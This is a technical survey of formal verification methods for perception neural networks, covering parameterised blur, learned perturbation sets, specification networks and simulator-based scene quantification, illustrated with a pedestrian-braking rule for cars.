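Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, using a small grid of weights called a kernel. For a camera that shakes along a diagonal, a 3-by-3 kernel gives a weight of 1/3 to the pixel itself and to each of its two neighbours on that diagonal. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, add a blur strength z between 0 and 1. The pixel's own weight becomes 1 − 2z/3 and each neighbour's weight z/3, so z = 0 leaves the image unchanged. A pixel with value 0.8 between two neighbours with value 0.2 becomes 0.8 − 0.4z. Every blurred pixel is a constant plus a multiple of z, so an extra layer with z as its only input can produce all the blurred images.

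They tested this on 50 CIFAR-10 pictures, using an 11.7-million-parameter version of ResNet18, a widely used image classifier. For a 3-by-3 kernel with equal weights and strengths up to 0.2, the verifier proved 46 cases and found counterexamples in four. For a 9-by-9 kernel at full strength, it proved 10 and found counterexamples in 40, though some of those may be unrecognisable to people too, since the kernel spans more than a quarter of the picture's 32-pixel width. An older method, which allows any kernel of a given size and lets each pixel vary separately, proved no cases on any of their networks.

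At intermediate strengths, the formula blends a sharp image with a blurred one. A camera that shakes half as far produces a shorter smear, which may not be among these blends, so each smear length needs its own proof.

*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (Duong, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses the term structural robustness for properties in which the input values change together. Examples are blur and audio filters, which apply the same weights everywhere, and time-warping, whose weights depend on the position in the recording. Sample i of a warped recording comes from position i + z·c_i in the original, where the engineer chooses the offsets c_i. If the offsets grow steadily, the recording plays faster or slower. The siren of an approaching ambulance changes in the same way, because all its tones rise by the same factor. A single number z could therefore cover every ambulance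 speed up to 25 m/s.

This takes much more computation than blur. The warping layer needs three ReLUs for each pair of positions, or about 48 million for a recording of 4,000 samples. The table shows some of Duong and colleagues' results.

| Change | Strength z up to | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur on images | 0.1 | 523 | 17 | 0 |
| Motion blur on images | 0.5 | 374 | 145 | 21 |
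| Motion blur on images | 1.0 | 202 | 294 | 44 |
| Time-warping of spoken commands | 0.1 | 281 | 0 | 79 |
| Time-warping of spoken commands | 0.2 | 80 | 0 | 280 |
| Time-warping of spoken commands | 0.3 | 19 | 0 | 341 |

Their headline figure, 78% of 5,508 problems, counts proofs and counterexamples together. Proofs alone make up 64%.

### A planted fire

*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) applies named parameters to an industrial network that detects wildfires in infrared images taken from aircraft. The researchers add an artificial fire signal to a recorded background without fire, so they know the image contains a fire without anyone having to label it.

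Their simplest property requires that the network's score never fall below its original value when the fire's strength is multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2. The verifier proved this for 1,134 of 2,011 backgrounds. For the other 877 (44%), it found a counterexample in which a stronger fire made the network less confident. The team uses these counterexamples to choose new training data.

A richer property varies the fire's position within a pixel (two parameters), the blur of the individual sensor, and the fire's intensity, and requires the score to stay above the alarm threshold for every combination. Verifiers cannot handle the manufacturer's formula for the blur, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network to imitate it, with errors below the sensor's noise, and put this network in front of the detector. With a limit of four hours per case, the verifier proved 548 cases, found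 counterexamples in 212, and ran out of time on 1,251. The proofs apply to the small network's version of the blur, and the researchers have not yet verified how closely it matches the original formula.

This comes close to a precondition that describes the object itself. It works because a distant new fire is smaller than a pixel, so its appearance depends almost entirely on the sensor. A pedestrian would have to stand 1.7 km from the example camera to be only one pixel tall. Closer pedestrians fill many pixels, whose values depend on their clothes and posture.

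### Changes learned from examples

Even the change from one video frame to the next has no simple formula. The car travels 46 cm between frames, which makes a pedestrian 30 m away appear 1.6% larger and a road marking 10 m away 4.8% larger, so no single scaling factor fits both. Snow or a pedestrian turning round is harder still to describe formally, because the new image contains details that the photograph lacks.

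A generative model can learn such changes from examples. It consists of an encoder, which turns an image into a short list of numbers called a code, and a generator G, which turns a code back into an image. If z0 is the code of the labelled photograph, the property becomes:

for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, f(G(z0 + δ)) = f(x0).

Distance is now measured between codes. If the model has learned well, a small change to a code alters the light or the pose and cannot produce a random scatter of pixels. The individual coordinates of a code usually don't correspond to named properties, unlike those of a generator driven by the physical state of a scene.

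Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, developed the idea using pairs of images, one a changed version of the other. Their generator takes the original image and a code for the change, and the perturbation set is everything it produces from codes of length up to ε. They require a good set to contain an image close to every real changed image. They trained a generator on twelve kinds of corruption of CIFAR-10 pictures, including blur and weather. They chose the values of ε from the data, with 10.2 corresponding to the 75th percentile of the code lengths.

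The average error of this generator was 0.005. If that is a mean squared difference per pixel, the measure that Wong and Kolter give as an example, it is much larger than the 0.00003 change from painting out a pedestrian 60 m away in an image from the example camera. A generator for street scenes could therefore meet the condition with the same error and still leave out every distant pedestrian.

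Their main results come from attacks, which search for images the network misclassifies but can't prove that none exist. At ε = 10.2, a network trained against the learned changes kept 55.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 10.1% for an ordinarily trained network. They also certified networks with a statistical method whose guarantees hold with high probability.

A strict proof has to pass the set of codes through both the generator and the network, and a good generator is large. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, avoid most of this work. They split the network into early layers, which extract features from the image, and late layers, which produce the decision. They then attach an exactly invertible encoder to the features. The verifier runs this encoder backwards to turn a set of codes into features, then passes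 the features through only the late layers. It therefore handles at most about 1,500 ReLUs, compared with up to 475,000 when using a generator.

They used images of faces, traffic signs and 3D objects, 64 or 128 pixels wide, and classifiers up to the size of ResNet18. One kind of property covers the codes on the straight line between the codes of two images, such as the same sign from two angles. The verifier proved 88% to 99% of these cases, mostly within seconds. On the faces, verification through a generator proved 59% to 66% of cases with small generators and none with a large one. For the property in the formula above, a full ball around a code, they proved fewer than 10% of cases even at ε = 0.01. This radius is about a hundredth of the codes' typical spread, since the codes roughly follow a standard normal distribution.

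The high rates for lines are therefore weak evidence about other variations of the same image. There is also no guarantee that the points on the line between the codes of two photographs of a woman, one from the front and one from behind, show her turning round. Hanspal and Lomuscio checked this for their own data by measuring how far the codes of real intermediate views lie from the line.

The method also uses the network under test to define the perturbation set. If the early layers extract the same features from an empty dark street and from the same street with a person in a dark coat, both images have the same code. A proof that the network outputs "continue" for every image in the perturbation set around the empty street then also covers the image with the person.

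All of these properties start from a photograph that somebody has labelled or a signal that somebody has planted. Their preconditions do not mention pedestrians, and a proof about one woman in a dark coat does not cover a man in a wheelchair. A larger ball of codes might include him, but it would also include images without any people. The engineer would then have to specify which codes show a pedestrian, which requires the same missing definition, written in terms of codes instead of pixels.

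## Another network as the definition of the object

A trained pedestrian detector is a formula over pixels, although not a readable one. Xie and colleagues put such a detector into the specification itself and call it a specification network. For the braking rule, an engineer trains a network g that outputs "yes" for images of a pedestrian on the road, and the property becomes:

for all x, if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = brake.

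If a second network g defines the object, the property becomes "for every image, if g outputs 'yes', f must brake". This keeps the form of the original sentence and covers every image without starting from a labelled photograph. But g has to detect "a pedestrian on the road". If it outputs "yes" for anyone in view, the property requires f to brake for people on the pavement. The people who label g's training images therefore have to decide who counts as on the road and how near a pedestrian must be.

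### Two networks in one query

A counterexample to this property is an image for which g outputs "yes" and f does not brake. To search for one, Xie and colleagues write both networks as constraints, as Reluplex does for a single network, require both to receive the same image, and add the two conditions that define a counterexample. The solver handles all of these as one system, regardless of which network a constraint came from.

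The method can be carried out by hand on images of four pixels with values from 0 to 1. Let g be the toy pedestrian network from the earlier examples, which outputs "yes" when x1 + x2 − x3 − x4 > 0.6, and let f brake when x1 + x2 > 0.5. A counterexample is an image on which g outputs "yes" and f does not brake, which requires x1 + x2 − x3 − x4 > 0.6 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0.5. Since x3 and x4 cannot be negative, the first condition makes x1 + x2 greater than 0.6, which contradicts the second. So f brakes for every image on which g outputs "yes". If f braked only when x1 + x2 > 0.7, the image (0.65, 0, 0, 0) would be a counterexample.

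In general, the property holds exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, meaning that no image solves the system. Theorem 1 in the paper has "satisfiable" here by mistake, since a solution would be a counterexample. The paper's explanation of the method is correct.

Xie and colleagues built their prototype on Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, without having to change its core. For verifiers that accept only one network at a time, the CAISAR platform of Alberti and colleagues automatically merges the networks into one. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object to any such merging, because the file the verifier checks is then no longer the file that runs in the product. Their version of the format keeps f and g separate.

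### What Xie and colleagues verified

They tried three kinds of property on handwritten digits and on ten classes of German traffic signs:

- Agreement: if g, trained to detect one class, outputs "yes", then f outputs that class. The braking rule has this form.
- Confidence: if the image resembles the training data and f assigns it to a given class, then f's confidence is above a threshold. Here the specification network is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input and usually does so badly for unfamiliar images.
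- Equivalence: f and a second network give the same outputs, up to a small error.

With five sets of networks and various thresholds, this made 2,200 tasks.

| Property | Images | Hidden nodes in f | Hidden nodes in g | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Digits, 28×28 | 30 | 30 | 50 | Counterexamples, one timeout |
| Agreement | Signs, 16×16 | 36 | 15 | 50 | All proved |
| Confidence | Digits, 14×14 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | All counterexamples |
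| Confidence | Signs, 16×16 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | All counterexamples |
| Equivalence | Digits, 28×28 | 60 | 60 | 50 | All counterexamples |
| Equivalence | Signs, 16×16 | 105 | 105 | 50 | All counterexamples |

Only 50 of the 2,200 tasks ended in a proof. Xie and colleagues did not train the networks to satisfy the properties, and they suspect that the low resolution of the signs explains the 50 successes. Such a proof also needs a check of how often g outputs "yes", because if it never does, the property holds for every f, including one that never brakes.

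The experiments were a proof of concept on tiny networks. A 16×16 image has 256 values, while one image from the example camera has about 24,000 times as many. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) argues that solver-based methods, including this one, cannot scale to large inputs and networks. Verifiers that compute bounds have advanced much further since 2022, but they still have to analyze both networks when a query contains two.

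### The bound on missed pedestrians

A proof says nothing directly about pedestrians, because g is a network and makes mistakes. It does, however, tie f's mistakes to g's. "If g outputs yes, f brakes" is equivalent to "if f does not brake, g did not output yes". So whenever f fails to brake for a real pedestrian, g has missed that pedestrian too. For any collection of images that show a pedestrian on the road,

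f's miss rate ≤ g's miss rate.

Whenever g makes the opposite error and outputs "yes" for an empty road, f has to brake, so f's rate of needless braking is at least g's false alarm rate.

Suppose g misses 50 of 10,000 pedestrians. Then f can miss only those 50, or 0.5%. Suppose also that g outputs "yes" for 0.1% of images of a clear road. At a constant frame rate, f then brakes needlessly for at least 3.6 seconds in every hour of clear road. An engineer can lower g's threshold to miss fewer people, but f will also brake for the additional false alarms.

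The engineer still has to measure g's miss rate on labelled images, and could test f on the same images instead. The proof has two advantages over that test. When the carmaker retrains f, the engineer can rerun the verifier and reuse the evidence about g. The inequality also holds separately for every kind of image. If g misses 0.5% of pedestrians in clear weather and 20% in fog, f misses at most 0.5% in clear weather and 20% in fog, even if nobody has tested f in fog.

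A simpler way to get the same guarantee is to run g alongside f in the car and brake whenever f outputs a brake command or g detects a pedestrian. This combination satisfies the property by construction, so no verifier is needed. Proving the property for f alone makes more sense when g is too large or too slow for the car's computer, but verifiers cannot handle a large g either. The networks that Xie and colleagues verified had 15 or 30 hidden nodes in the detector, so running g in the car would take almost no compute.

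### Images of noise on which g outputs "yes"

A perfect condition for "pedestrian" would exclude all images of static, but there are so many possible ones that a trained g outputs "yes" on some of them. The property then requires f to brake on these images. If f doesn't, the verifier returns one as a counterexample, although f was right to drive on.

Xie and colleagues show the effect with their confidence property. Without the autoencoder, the counterexamples for digits were often random noise, and none looked close to a real digit. With the autoencoder in the precondition, the examples they show were much more like handwriting. An engineer could add an autoencoder a to the braking rule in the same way:

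for all x, if g(x) = yes and ‖a(x) − x‖ ≤ ε, then f(x) = brake.

This gives a formal meaning to "realistic image", which the pixel version of the rule lacked, but it weakens the bound. When f misses a pedestrian, either g missed them or the autoencoder reproduced the image badly, so f's miss rate is at most the sum of the two rates. If g misses 0.5% of pedestrians and the autoencoder rejects 2% of the images that show one, f could miss up to 2.5%. The rejected images are likely to be the unusual ones, such as a person in a carnival costume or a street in heavy snow.

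### Blind spots that both networks share

Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. The bound holds without this precaution, but the property then exposes fewer of f's mistakes. Suppose f and g each miss 1% of pedestrians, and the engineer retrains f until it satisfies the property, without losing any pedestrian it already detected. The retrained f misses only the pedestrians that both networks missed at the start. If the errors were independent, that would be 0.01% of pedestrians. If both networks missed the same people, it would still be 1%, and the property could have held before retraining.

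Experience with ordinary software suggests that two networks will not fail independently. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes Knight and Leveson's 1986 finding that independently written versions of a program do not fail independently, and the theoretical explanation that some inputs are hard for every version. A person in a dark coat on an unlit street is probably hard for every camera network.

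In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), models had to click on the right place in an image. A second call of the same model caught 4 of 23 errors, while a different model caught 14 and missed 9. The sample is small, but the different model clearly helped. If pedestrian detectors behaved like this, a check by a different model would reduce the 1% in the example to about 0.4%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that the errors of language models become more similar as the models become more capable. If this carries over to vision, better detectors would make weaker checks on each other.

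Engineers can measure the overlap on labelled images. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) scores a group of detectors as 1 minus the average, over all images, of the share of errors common to all of them. If all detectors share errors on a quarter of the objects in one image out of ten and on none in the others, the score is 0.975. But the score depends on the test set, so if no test image shows a wheelchair user, a blind spot for wheelchair users does not affect it.

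### Who would vouch for g

A carmaker that trains its own g also sets its own definition of a pedestrian. Xie and colleagues suggest instead using public collections of specification networks, or reference networks supplied by regulators or by certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV.

An official g would let regulators test one network thoroughly and then use it to check every car. But the regulator would have to choose g's threshold, which would set a minimum rate of needless braking for all cars. Carmakers already argue that the US braking standard would make cars brake erratically, and an official g would give them a specific network to blame. If the regulator kept g secret so that nobody could tailor f to it, the regulator would have to run the verifier itself and would need the carmaker's weights.

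Neider, one of the inventors of specification networks, is also a co-author of the research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). In it, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues argue that when a perception component outputs "pedestrian", it should also supply its evidence, an estimate of its uncertainty, and the conditions under which its answer is reliable. A g that outputs only "yes" or "no" supplies none of this. They also hold that large general-purpose models may draft specifications but should not be the authority that validates them.

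### A condition on the network's own late layers

Cheng and colleagues had already used a learned condition in 2019, for the Audi network that computes the next point to steer towards. Their condition h receives the values in one of f's late layers instead of the image. People label images by whether, for example, the road bends sharply to the right, and h learns to reproduce these labels from the late-layer values. The query to the verifier then includes only h and the last layers of f, not the early layers or the millions of pixels. VNN-LIB 2.0 also supports such conditions, since Roy and colleagues added a way to refer to hidden layers.

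Checking every possible combination of late-layer values would include many that no camera image produces. Cheng and colleagues therefore recorded each node's smallest and largest values over training images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, and sometimes the differences between neighbouring nodes. The proof covers only values within these limits, so the car needs a monitor that compares the values from each new image with the limits and warns when the proof does not apply.

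Under this condition, they proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead in that case, and they suspect that this reflects a real weakness in the network.

The classifier they trained to detect traffic in the neighbouring lanes did little better than chance, probably because late layers discard whatever the network does not need for its output. This limits the method for the pedestrian rule. If f ignores people in wheelchairs, its late layers may contain no trace of them, in which case no h can detect them there. An engineer who cannot train h for "wheelchair user" at least learns that f may have a serious flaw, but the problem stays hidden if the training images contain too few wheelchair users to reveal it.

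Cheng and colleagues also consider an imperfect h. They let γ be the probability that an image has the property, such as a bend to the right, but h fails to report it. They conclude that the correctness claim holds with probability 1 − γ, assuming the network also behaved safely on the training images. Because γ is a share of all images, it can be much lower than h's miss rate. If 2% of images show a pedestrian on the road and h misses 5% of these, γ is 0.1% and the guarantee is 99.9%. The bound in terms of g's miss rate avoids this problem because it counts only images with pedestrians.

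### Concepts from a vision-language model

Using a separate network for each concept becomes laborious when a specification mentions many concepts. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) takes all its concepts from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to give an image and a matching caption similar codes. The strength of "metallic" in an image is the similarity between the image's code and the average code of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object".

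Their specification language, Con_spec, compares how strongly an image fits different concepts. For example, "if f outputs truck, then wheels > ears" means that an image f classifies as a truck fits "wheels" better than "ears". They used RIVAL10, a set of 26,000 images in ten classes, in which people have marked 18 attributes. They counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the images in that class had it. Pairing relevant with irrelevant attributes gave 522 comparisons, 72 of them for trucks. A person can read such a list and object to an entry. On the test images, the comparisons for trucks mostly held, except those involving "text".

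Including CLIP's own image network in the verification would take a lot of computation, so Mangal and colleagues instead fitted a linear map from the 512 late-layer values of the network under test, a ResNet18, to CLIP's codes. The map captures about 79% of the variation. In one example, the ResNet18 classified an image of a plane as a ship. CLIP itself classified the image correctly, but the code produced by the map also meant "ship", so the definition meant to expose the error reproduced it.

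The remaining constraints are linear, and each check took seconds at most. But the properties held only in small regions around the codes of known images, and the few regions where every comparison held each contained only one code. Mangal and colleagues liken these results to local robustness proofs, and often found that noise in the regions caused the violations. They suggest using the comparisons as checks while a system runs, and *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) uses the same kind of map to do this.

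For the braking rule, an engineer could write "if person > lamp post and person > empty road, then brake". The alternatives the engineer chooses become part of the definition. A pedestrian 60 m away fills about 236 of the two million pixels, so "empty road" may well fit the image better than "person". The checks that Mangal and colleagues report run from the output to the concept, the reverse of the braking rule. Proving "if f brakes, then person > lamp post" would help prevent needless braking, but a network that never brakes also satisfies it.

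### Locating a person and changing only her

A network can also help to write a specification without deciding whether the rule applies. *Deeper Notions of Correctness in Image-Based DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2023) uses a network to find an object in a photograph, then allows changes only to that object's pixels. For the woman in the dark coat, the segmentation network marks the coat, and the property requires f to brake whatever the coat's colour. A proof of this property would cover a white coat. A pixel distance around the original photograph large enough to include the white coat would also include images in which she has vanished.

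Toledo and colleagues tested a network that classifies faces as male or female. They required its answer to stay the same when the skin changed to another natural tone or the hair to another colour. A small added network recolours the pixels marked as skin or hair. It has five inputs, four for the colour and one for its intensity. They limited the intensity because a solid colour would erase the face. Recolouring a pedestrian's coat needs the same limit, since at night a coat the exact colour of the asphalt may be invisible.

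Generating the skin-tone and hair-colour properties for 8,417 photographs took under 30 minutes, whereas marking the regions by hand would have taken about 500 working days. Three search methods found violations in 437 photographs (5.2%) for skin tone and 502 (6.0%) for hair colour. These methods look for counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist, so the true rates may be higher.

Errors in the marked region matter more once a verifier uses it. If the segmentation network marks only the left half of the coat, a proof covers coats with one dark half and one half of any colour, but not a white coat. Toledo and colleagues call this a false guarantee. But a person can see from the marked region that half of the coat is missing, which is much easier than judging the weights of g.

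Colour is one of the simplest changes. Toledo and colleagues would also like to vary a person's position and pose, but even removing an object from a photograph is difficult, because something has to fill the gap it leaves. Each property still starts from one photograph, so it covers one woman in coats of different colours.

### Specifications from plain English

*Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) lets the user write the property as a sentence. For "the bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded", a language model extracts the object (beak) and the change (occlude). A detector that accepts free-text descriptions then draws a box around the beak in the photograph, and a program generates an ordinary robustness property for the pixels in that box, which the verifier can check without modification.

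They tested the two steps on a collection of bird photographs and a table of credit applicants, and judged the results by hand. Language models identified the right object or the right change in 85% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the data. Finding the object in the bird photographs was much harder. The best single setting of the detector succeeded in 55% of cases. At least one setting succeeded in 83%, but someone has to recognise which one.

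The user must therefore approve the marked region, and the method returns "unknown" if the user rejects it. In 1,000 photographs, even with the best setting, the user would have to catch about 450 wrong boxes. Elboher and colleagues write that the approach does not sacrifice soundness, which is true of the verifier's answer to the generated query. But if the user approves a box around the wrong object, the proof is valid for a property that nobody intended.

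The sentence "if a pedestrian is on the road, brake" does not fit this scheme. The language model must choose one of nine image changes, such as removing an object, adding noise or rotating, and the property requires the network's answer for the given photograph to stay the same after the change. "Brake for this woman even if her umbrella is missing" would fit if the network already brakes for her in the photograph.

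Elboher and colleagues describe an audio property, that a network still detects an emergency siren when drilling noise gets louder. A detector would find the seconds that contain the drilling, and the property would allow a higher volume during those seconds. They did not build this version, which would still have to start from a recording of a siren.

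## Quantifying over scenes instead of images

A specification network has to work out from the pixels whether an image shows a pedestrian, and it is sometimes wrong. A driving simulator draws a pedestrian only when its input contains one, so the answer for a simulated image is known before the image exists.

Let s stand for the simulator's input, a list of scene parameters such as the position of a pedestrian, the speed of the car and the height of the sun. Let g be the program that turns s into a camera image, and S the set of scenes it accepts. The template for a property becomes:

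for all s in S, if pre(s) then post(s, f(g(s))).

For the braking rule, let d be the distance to the pedestrian in metres, y the pedestrian's sideways distance from the centre of a lane 3.5 m wide, and v the car's speed in metres per second. An engineer can now write:

for all s in S, if 0 ≤ d ≤ 25 and −1.75 ≤ y ≤ 1.75 and v ≤ 13.9, then f(g(s)) = brake.

This property is almost the same as the one for the controller that received a distance, except that f now receives an image. "On the road" is now a limit on y. The postcondition can refer to s, so the engineer can also make the required deceleration depend on the distance, as v²/(2(d − 0.5v)). The property no longer covers images of static, because g never produces them.

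The new form also avoids the "there exists" that keeps verifiers from using the indirect definition of a pedestrian. The requirement "f brakes for every image that some scene with a pedestrian produces" means the same as "for every scene with a pedestrian, f brakes for the image it produces", but the second version contains only "for all". However, the verifier has to analyze g as well as f, and the proof covers only images that g can produce.

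### Recovering the scene from the image

Girard-Satabin and colleagues proposed this form in *CAMUS*. They also split the driving network into a perception part p, which extracts information from the image, and a reasoning part r, which decides what to do with it. The perception part should recover the scene parameters, up to a tolerance ε:

for all s in S, ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε.

The formula resembles local robustness, but its ε limits an error in the description of the world, such as a distance in metres, rather than a change in pixel values. An engineer can drop parameters that don't matter for driving, such as decoration or image noise, and require p to recover only the number of pedestrians and their positions.

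A single ε for everything is risky. If the tolerance is 1 and the list s contains both a distance in metres and the number of pedestrians, p may be wrong by a metre, but it may also report no pedestrian when there is one. The braking rule therefore needs separate tolerances. Let n be the number of pedestrians, and let n′, d′ and y′ be the values that p reports:

for all s in S, n′ = n, and if n = 1 then |d′ − d| ≤ 1 and |y′ − y| ≤ 0.3.

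The reasoning part receives only measurements, so its half of the rule is the easy kind of property. Its limits are widened to 26 m and 2.05 m to allow for errors in p.

The split lets engineers prove p once and then check r separately for each country's traffic rules. Girard-Satabin and colleagues concede that a single network for both tasks is often much more efficient, and that their formulation may make the problem harder. They compare the formulation to coding rules for safety-critical software, which also restrict programmers in return for better guarantees.

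Some scenes make the requirement impossible to meet. If two scenes produce the same image, p has the same output for both, and that output can be within ε of both true distances only if they differ by at most 2ε. Suppose a parked car hides the feet of an adult at 40 m in one scene and a child at 20 m in another, and both look equally tall to the example camera. If the two images are identical, ε must be at least 10 m. A person completely hidden behind a van produces the same image as no person, so no p can be correct for both scenes. The engineer has to exclude such scenes from S. A simulator makes this fairly easy because it can count the pedestrian's visible pixels, so the precondition can require, say, at least 200.

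### A first proof, on white pixels

The 2020 conference version of *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin et al.) includes a toy experiment with N×N-pixel images that are black except for white pixels representing obstacles. A small network has to output "change direction" if at least one pixel in the lower half, the danger zone, is white, and "no change" otherwise.

The researchers translated the trained network into logical formulas and had four general-purpose solvers search for an image in which the network misses an obstacle in the danger zone. No such image exists for N = 3, 5 or 7. Z3, the fastest solver, proved this in 0.04, 30 and 434 seconds, respectively. CVC4 proved it for N = 3 and 5 but exceeded the one-hour time limit for N = 7, and the other two solvers settled none of the three cases.

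The network was trained on at most 500 images of each size. For N = 7, the formulas require only that each pixel be 0 or 1, which allows 2^49 images, or about 560 trillion. The paper's total is 19,650, the number of such images with at most three obstacles.

However, the experiment does not test the proposal's new idea, because the formulas contain no g. The "simulator" is just the condition that every pixel is 0 or 1. The precondition, that some pixel in the lower half is white, is a readable condition on pixels, and nobody has such a condition for pedestrians. Girard-Satabin and colleagues left expressing a real simulator as formulas to future work. Other researchers have since found several ways to do this for simple scenes.

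### A camera rewritten as a network

Neural network verifiers take neural networks as input, so one option is to express the camera as a network too. A ReLU network cannot do this exactly, because perspective requires division. A point x metres to the side and z metres ahead appears F·x/z pixels from the centre of the image, where F is the focal length in pixels.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, solved this for an aircraft that lands using a camera. They described the aircraft by where the ends of the runway's edge lines appear in the image, instead of by its position and pitch. All the divisions occur in converting from one description to the other, outside the network. Whether an edge line crosses a given pixel then depends on the signs of a few sums, which ReLUs can compute without error. The resulting network's weights follow from the geometry, without training, and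 it produces the same image as an ideal pinhole camera.

The researchers joined this network to the landing controller so that the verifier could check a single network whose inputs describe the aircraft. They divided the possible inputs into 4,096 regions and used the aircraft's equations of motion to calculate which control actions are safe in each. Checking one region took 76 seconds on average, or about 3.6 days for all of them. They report that the controller keeps the aircraft out of a specified unsafe region during the landing.

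The images in this proof measure 16 by 16 pixels and contain two white lines on black, without noise. Each line takes 68 ReLUs per pixel, or 17,408 in all. In the example camera's image, one line would need 141 million. A pedestrian is also much more complex than a line, and Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* that each new kind of scene needs a new model of this sort.

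### All the images from a range of positions

Computer graphics usually builds objects out of triangles, which can represent a street much better than two lines can. Mitra and colleagues describe a method by Habeeb and colleagues that works on such scenes. Because images have a limited number of pixels, a camera can move slightly without changing the image. The method divides the camera's possible positions into image-invariant regions, and the camera takes exactly the same picture from every position in a region. The controller then has to process only one image per region, and no verifier has to reason about a set of images.

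The problem is the number of regions. In the example camera, the edge of a post 10 m away shifts by one pixel when the camera moves 1 cm sideways, and an edge 30 m away shifts by one pixel when the camera moves 3 cm. Each edge changes the image at different camera positions, and the number of regions multiplies again when the camera can also move forwards and upwards. The largest scenes that Habeeb and colleagues tried had 800 triangle edges, and verification took about an hour.

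A later version computes a lower and an upper limit for each pixel over a whole range of positions, which Mitra and colleagues call an interval image. They report that this handles substantially larger problems. The limits define a box of images, including some that the camera would not take from any position. This can make the pedestrian rule impossible to prove. A pedestrian 60 m away is about 8 pixels wide. If the car's heading may vary by half a degree, she can appear anywhere in a strip 17 pixels wide, and every pixel of the strip shows the road for some heading. The box therefore contains an image of an empty road. A sensible network does not brake for an empty road, so no verifier can prove that it brakes for every image in the box. The engineer has to split the headings into much narrower ranges and prove the rule for each one.

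Neural rendering has extended such bounds to photorealistic scenes. A Gaussian splat scene represents a place as many coloured, partly transparent blobs, which a program can learn from ordinary camera images. To draw a pixel, the renderer projects the blobs onto the image and blends their colours in order of distance. In *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) compute bounds for every pixel over a range of camera positions and angles.

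Sorting the blobs by distance was one of the hard steps. If the camera's position is uncertain, any of several blobs may be nearest, and a careless bound adds up their colours, which can make white a possible value for the pixel. Li and colleagues replaced the sorting by calculating, for each pair of blobs, whether one hides the other. Their program handles scenes with up to 750,000 blobs and runs 2 to 14 times faster than the only earlier method of this kind, which uses triangles and cannot handle a camera that turns.

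This reduces the difference between drawn and real images, at least for places that somebody has photographed. But a reconstructed street contains only the people who were there when it was photographed. The scene parameters are the positions, shapes and colours of hundreds of thousands of blobs, and none of them represents "pedestrian". An engineer could mark the blobs that make up one woman and move them around, but the property would then cover only that woman, in that posture and that coat.

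### Generators trained on simulator images

A network can also learn g from examples. Such a network generates an image from the state of the world, rather than by varying a known photograph. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained one for an aircraft that has to stay on a runway while taxiing. Their generator receives the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two random numbers, and outputs the view from a camera on the wing. The random numbers account for differences between images taken with the same heading and distance from the centre line, for example at different points along the runway.

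The generator and the controller together form a network with four inputs instead of one per pixel. The researchers divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and used ordinary verification tools on each. According to Cai, Fan and Bak, in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, the researchers made this feasible by shrinking the images from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 in grey and training a smaller network to imitate the generator.

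The proof holds only for images that the generator can produce, so Sydney Katz and colleagues also measured the generator's recall, an estimate of how much of the range of plausible images it covers. Few specifications include this useful measurement. But the plausible images came from the flight simulator X-Plane, so the recall measures only how well the generator covers simulated images.

In proofs about a moving vehicle, errors also build up from step to step. Suppose an aircraft starts within 1 m of the centre line, and the controller turns it 0.1 radians towards the line for every metre it is off. After one second at 5 m/s, it has halved its distance to at most 0.5 m. A verifier that records only the range of positions (−1 to 1 m) and the range of headings (−0.1 to 0.1) loses the fact that heading depends on position. It must allow for an aircraft that is 1 m to the right and pointing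 further right, which would end up 1.5 m away. If the same loss occurs at every step, the computed range extends past the edges of a 20 m wide runway after six steps, although the real aircraft keeps getting closer to the centre. Cai and colleagues reduce this error by joining the generator, controller and equations of motion over several time steps into one large network and bounding it as a whole.

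They also introduced a benchmark much closer to the pedestrian rule, in which a car must stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. The images come from the driving simulator CARLA. One network estimates the distance from the image, and a second uses this distance and the true speed to set the brakes, 20 times per second. The car starts up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s, and a grid divides these starting states into 10,000 cells.

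Two recent papers criticise the random inputs of such generators. These inputs have no physical meaning, so nobody can tell which conditions a proof over them covers, and their range tends to produce far more images than the camera would take. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) remove the random inputs in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. Their generator is a world model, a network that predicts what a sensor would record, and it produces exactly one image for each state. They train it partly to produce images that draw the same response from the controller as the simulator's images do.

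For a car approaching a stopped vehicle, they wrote the property as

d ≥ 0 at every step, and d ≤ 3.5 m at the end.

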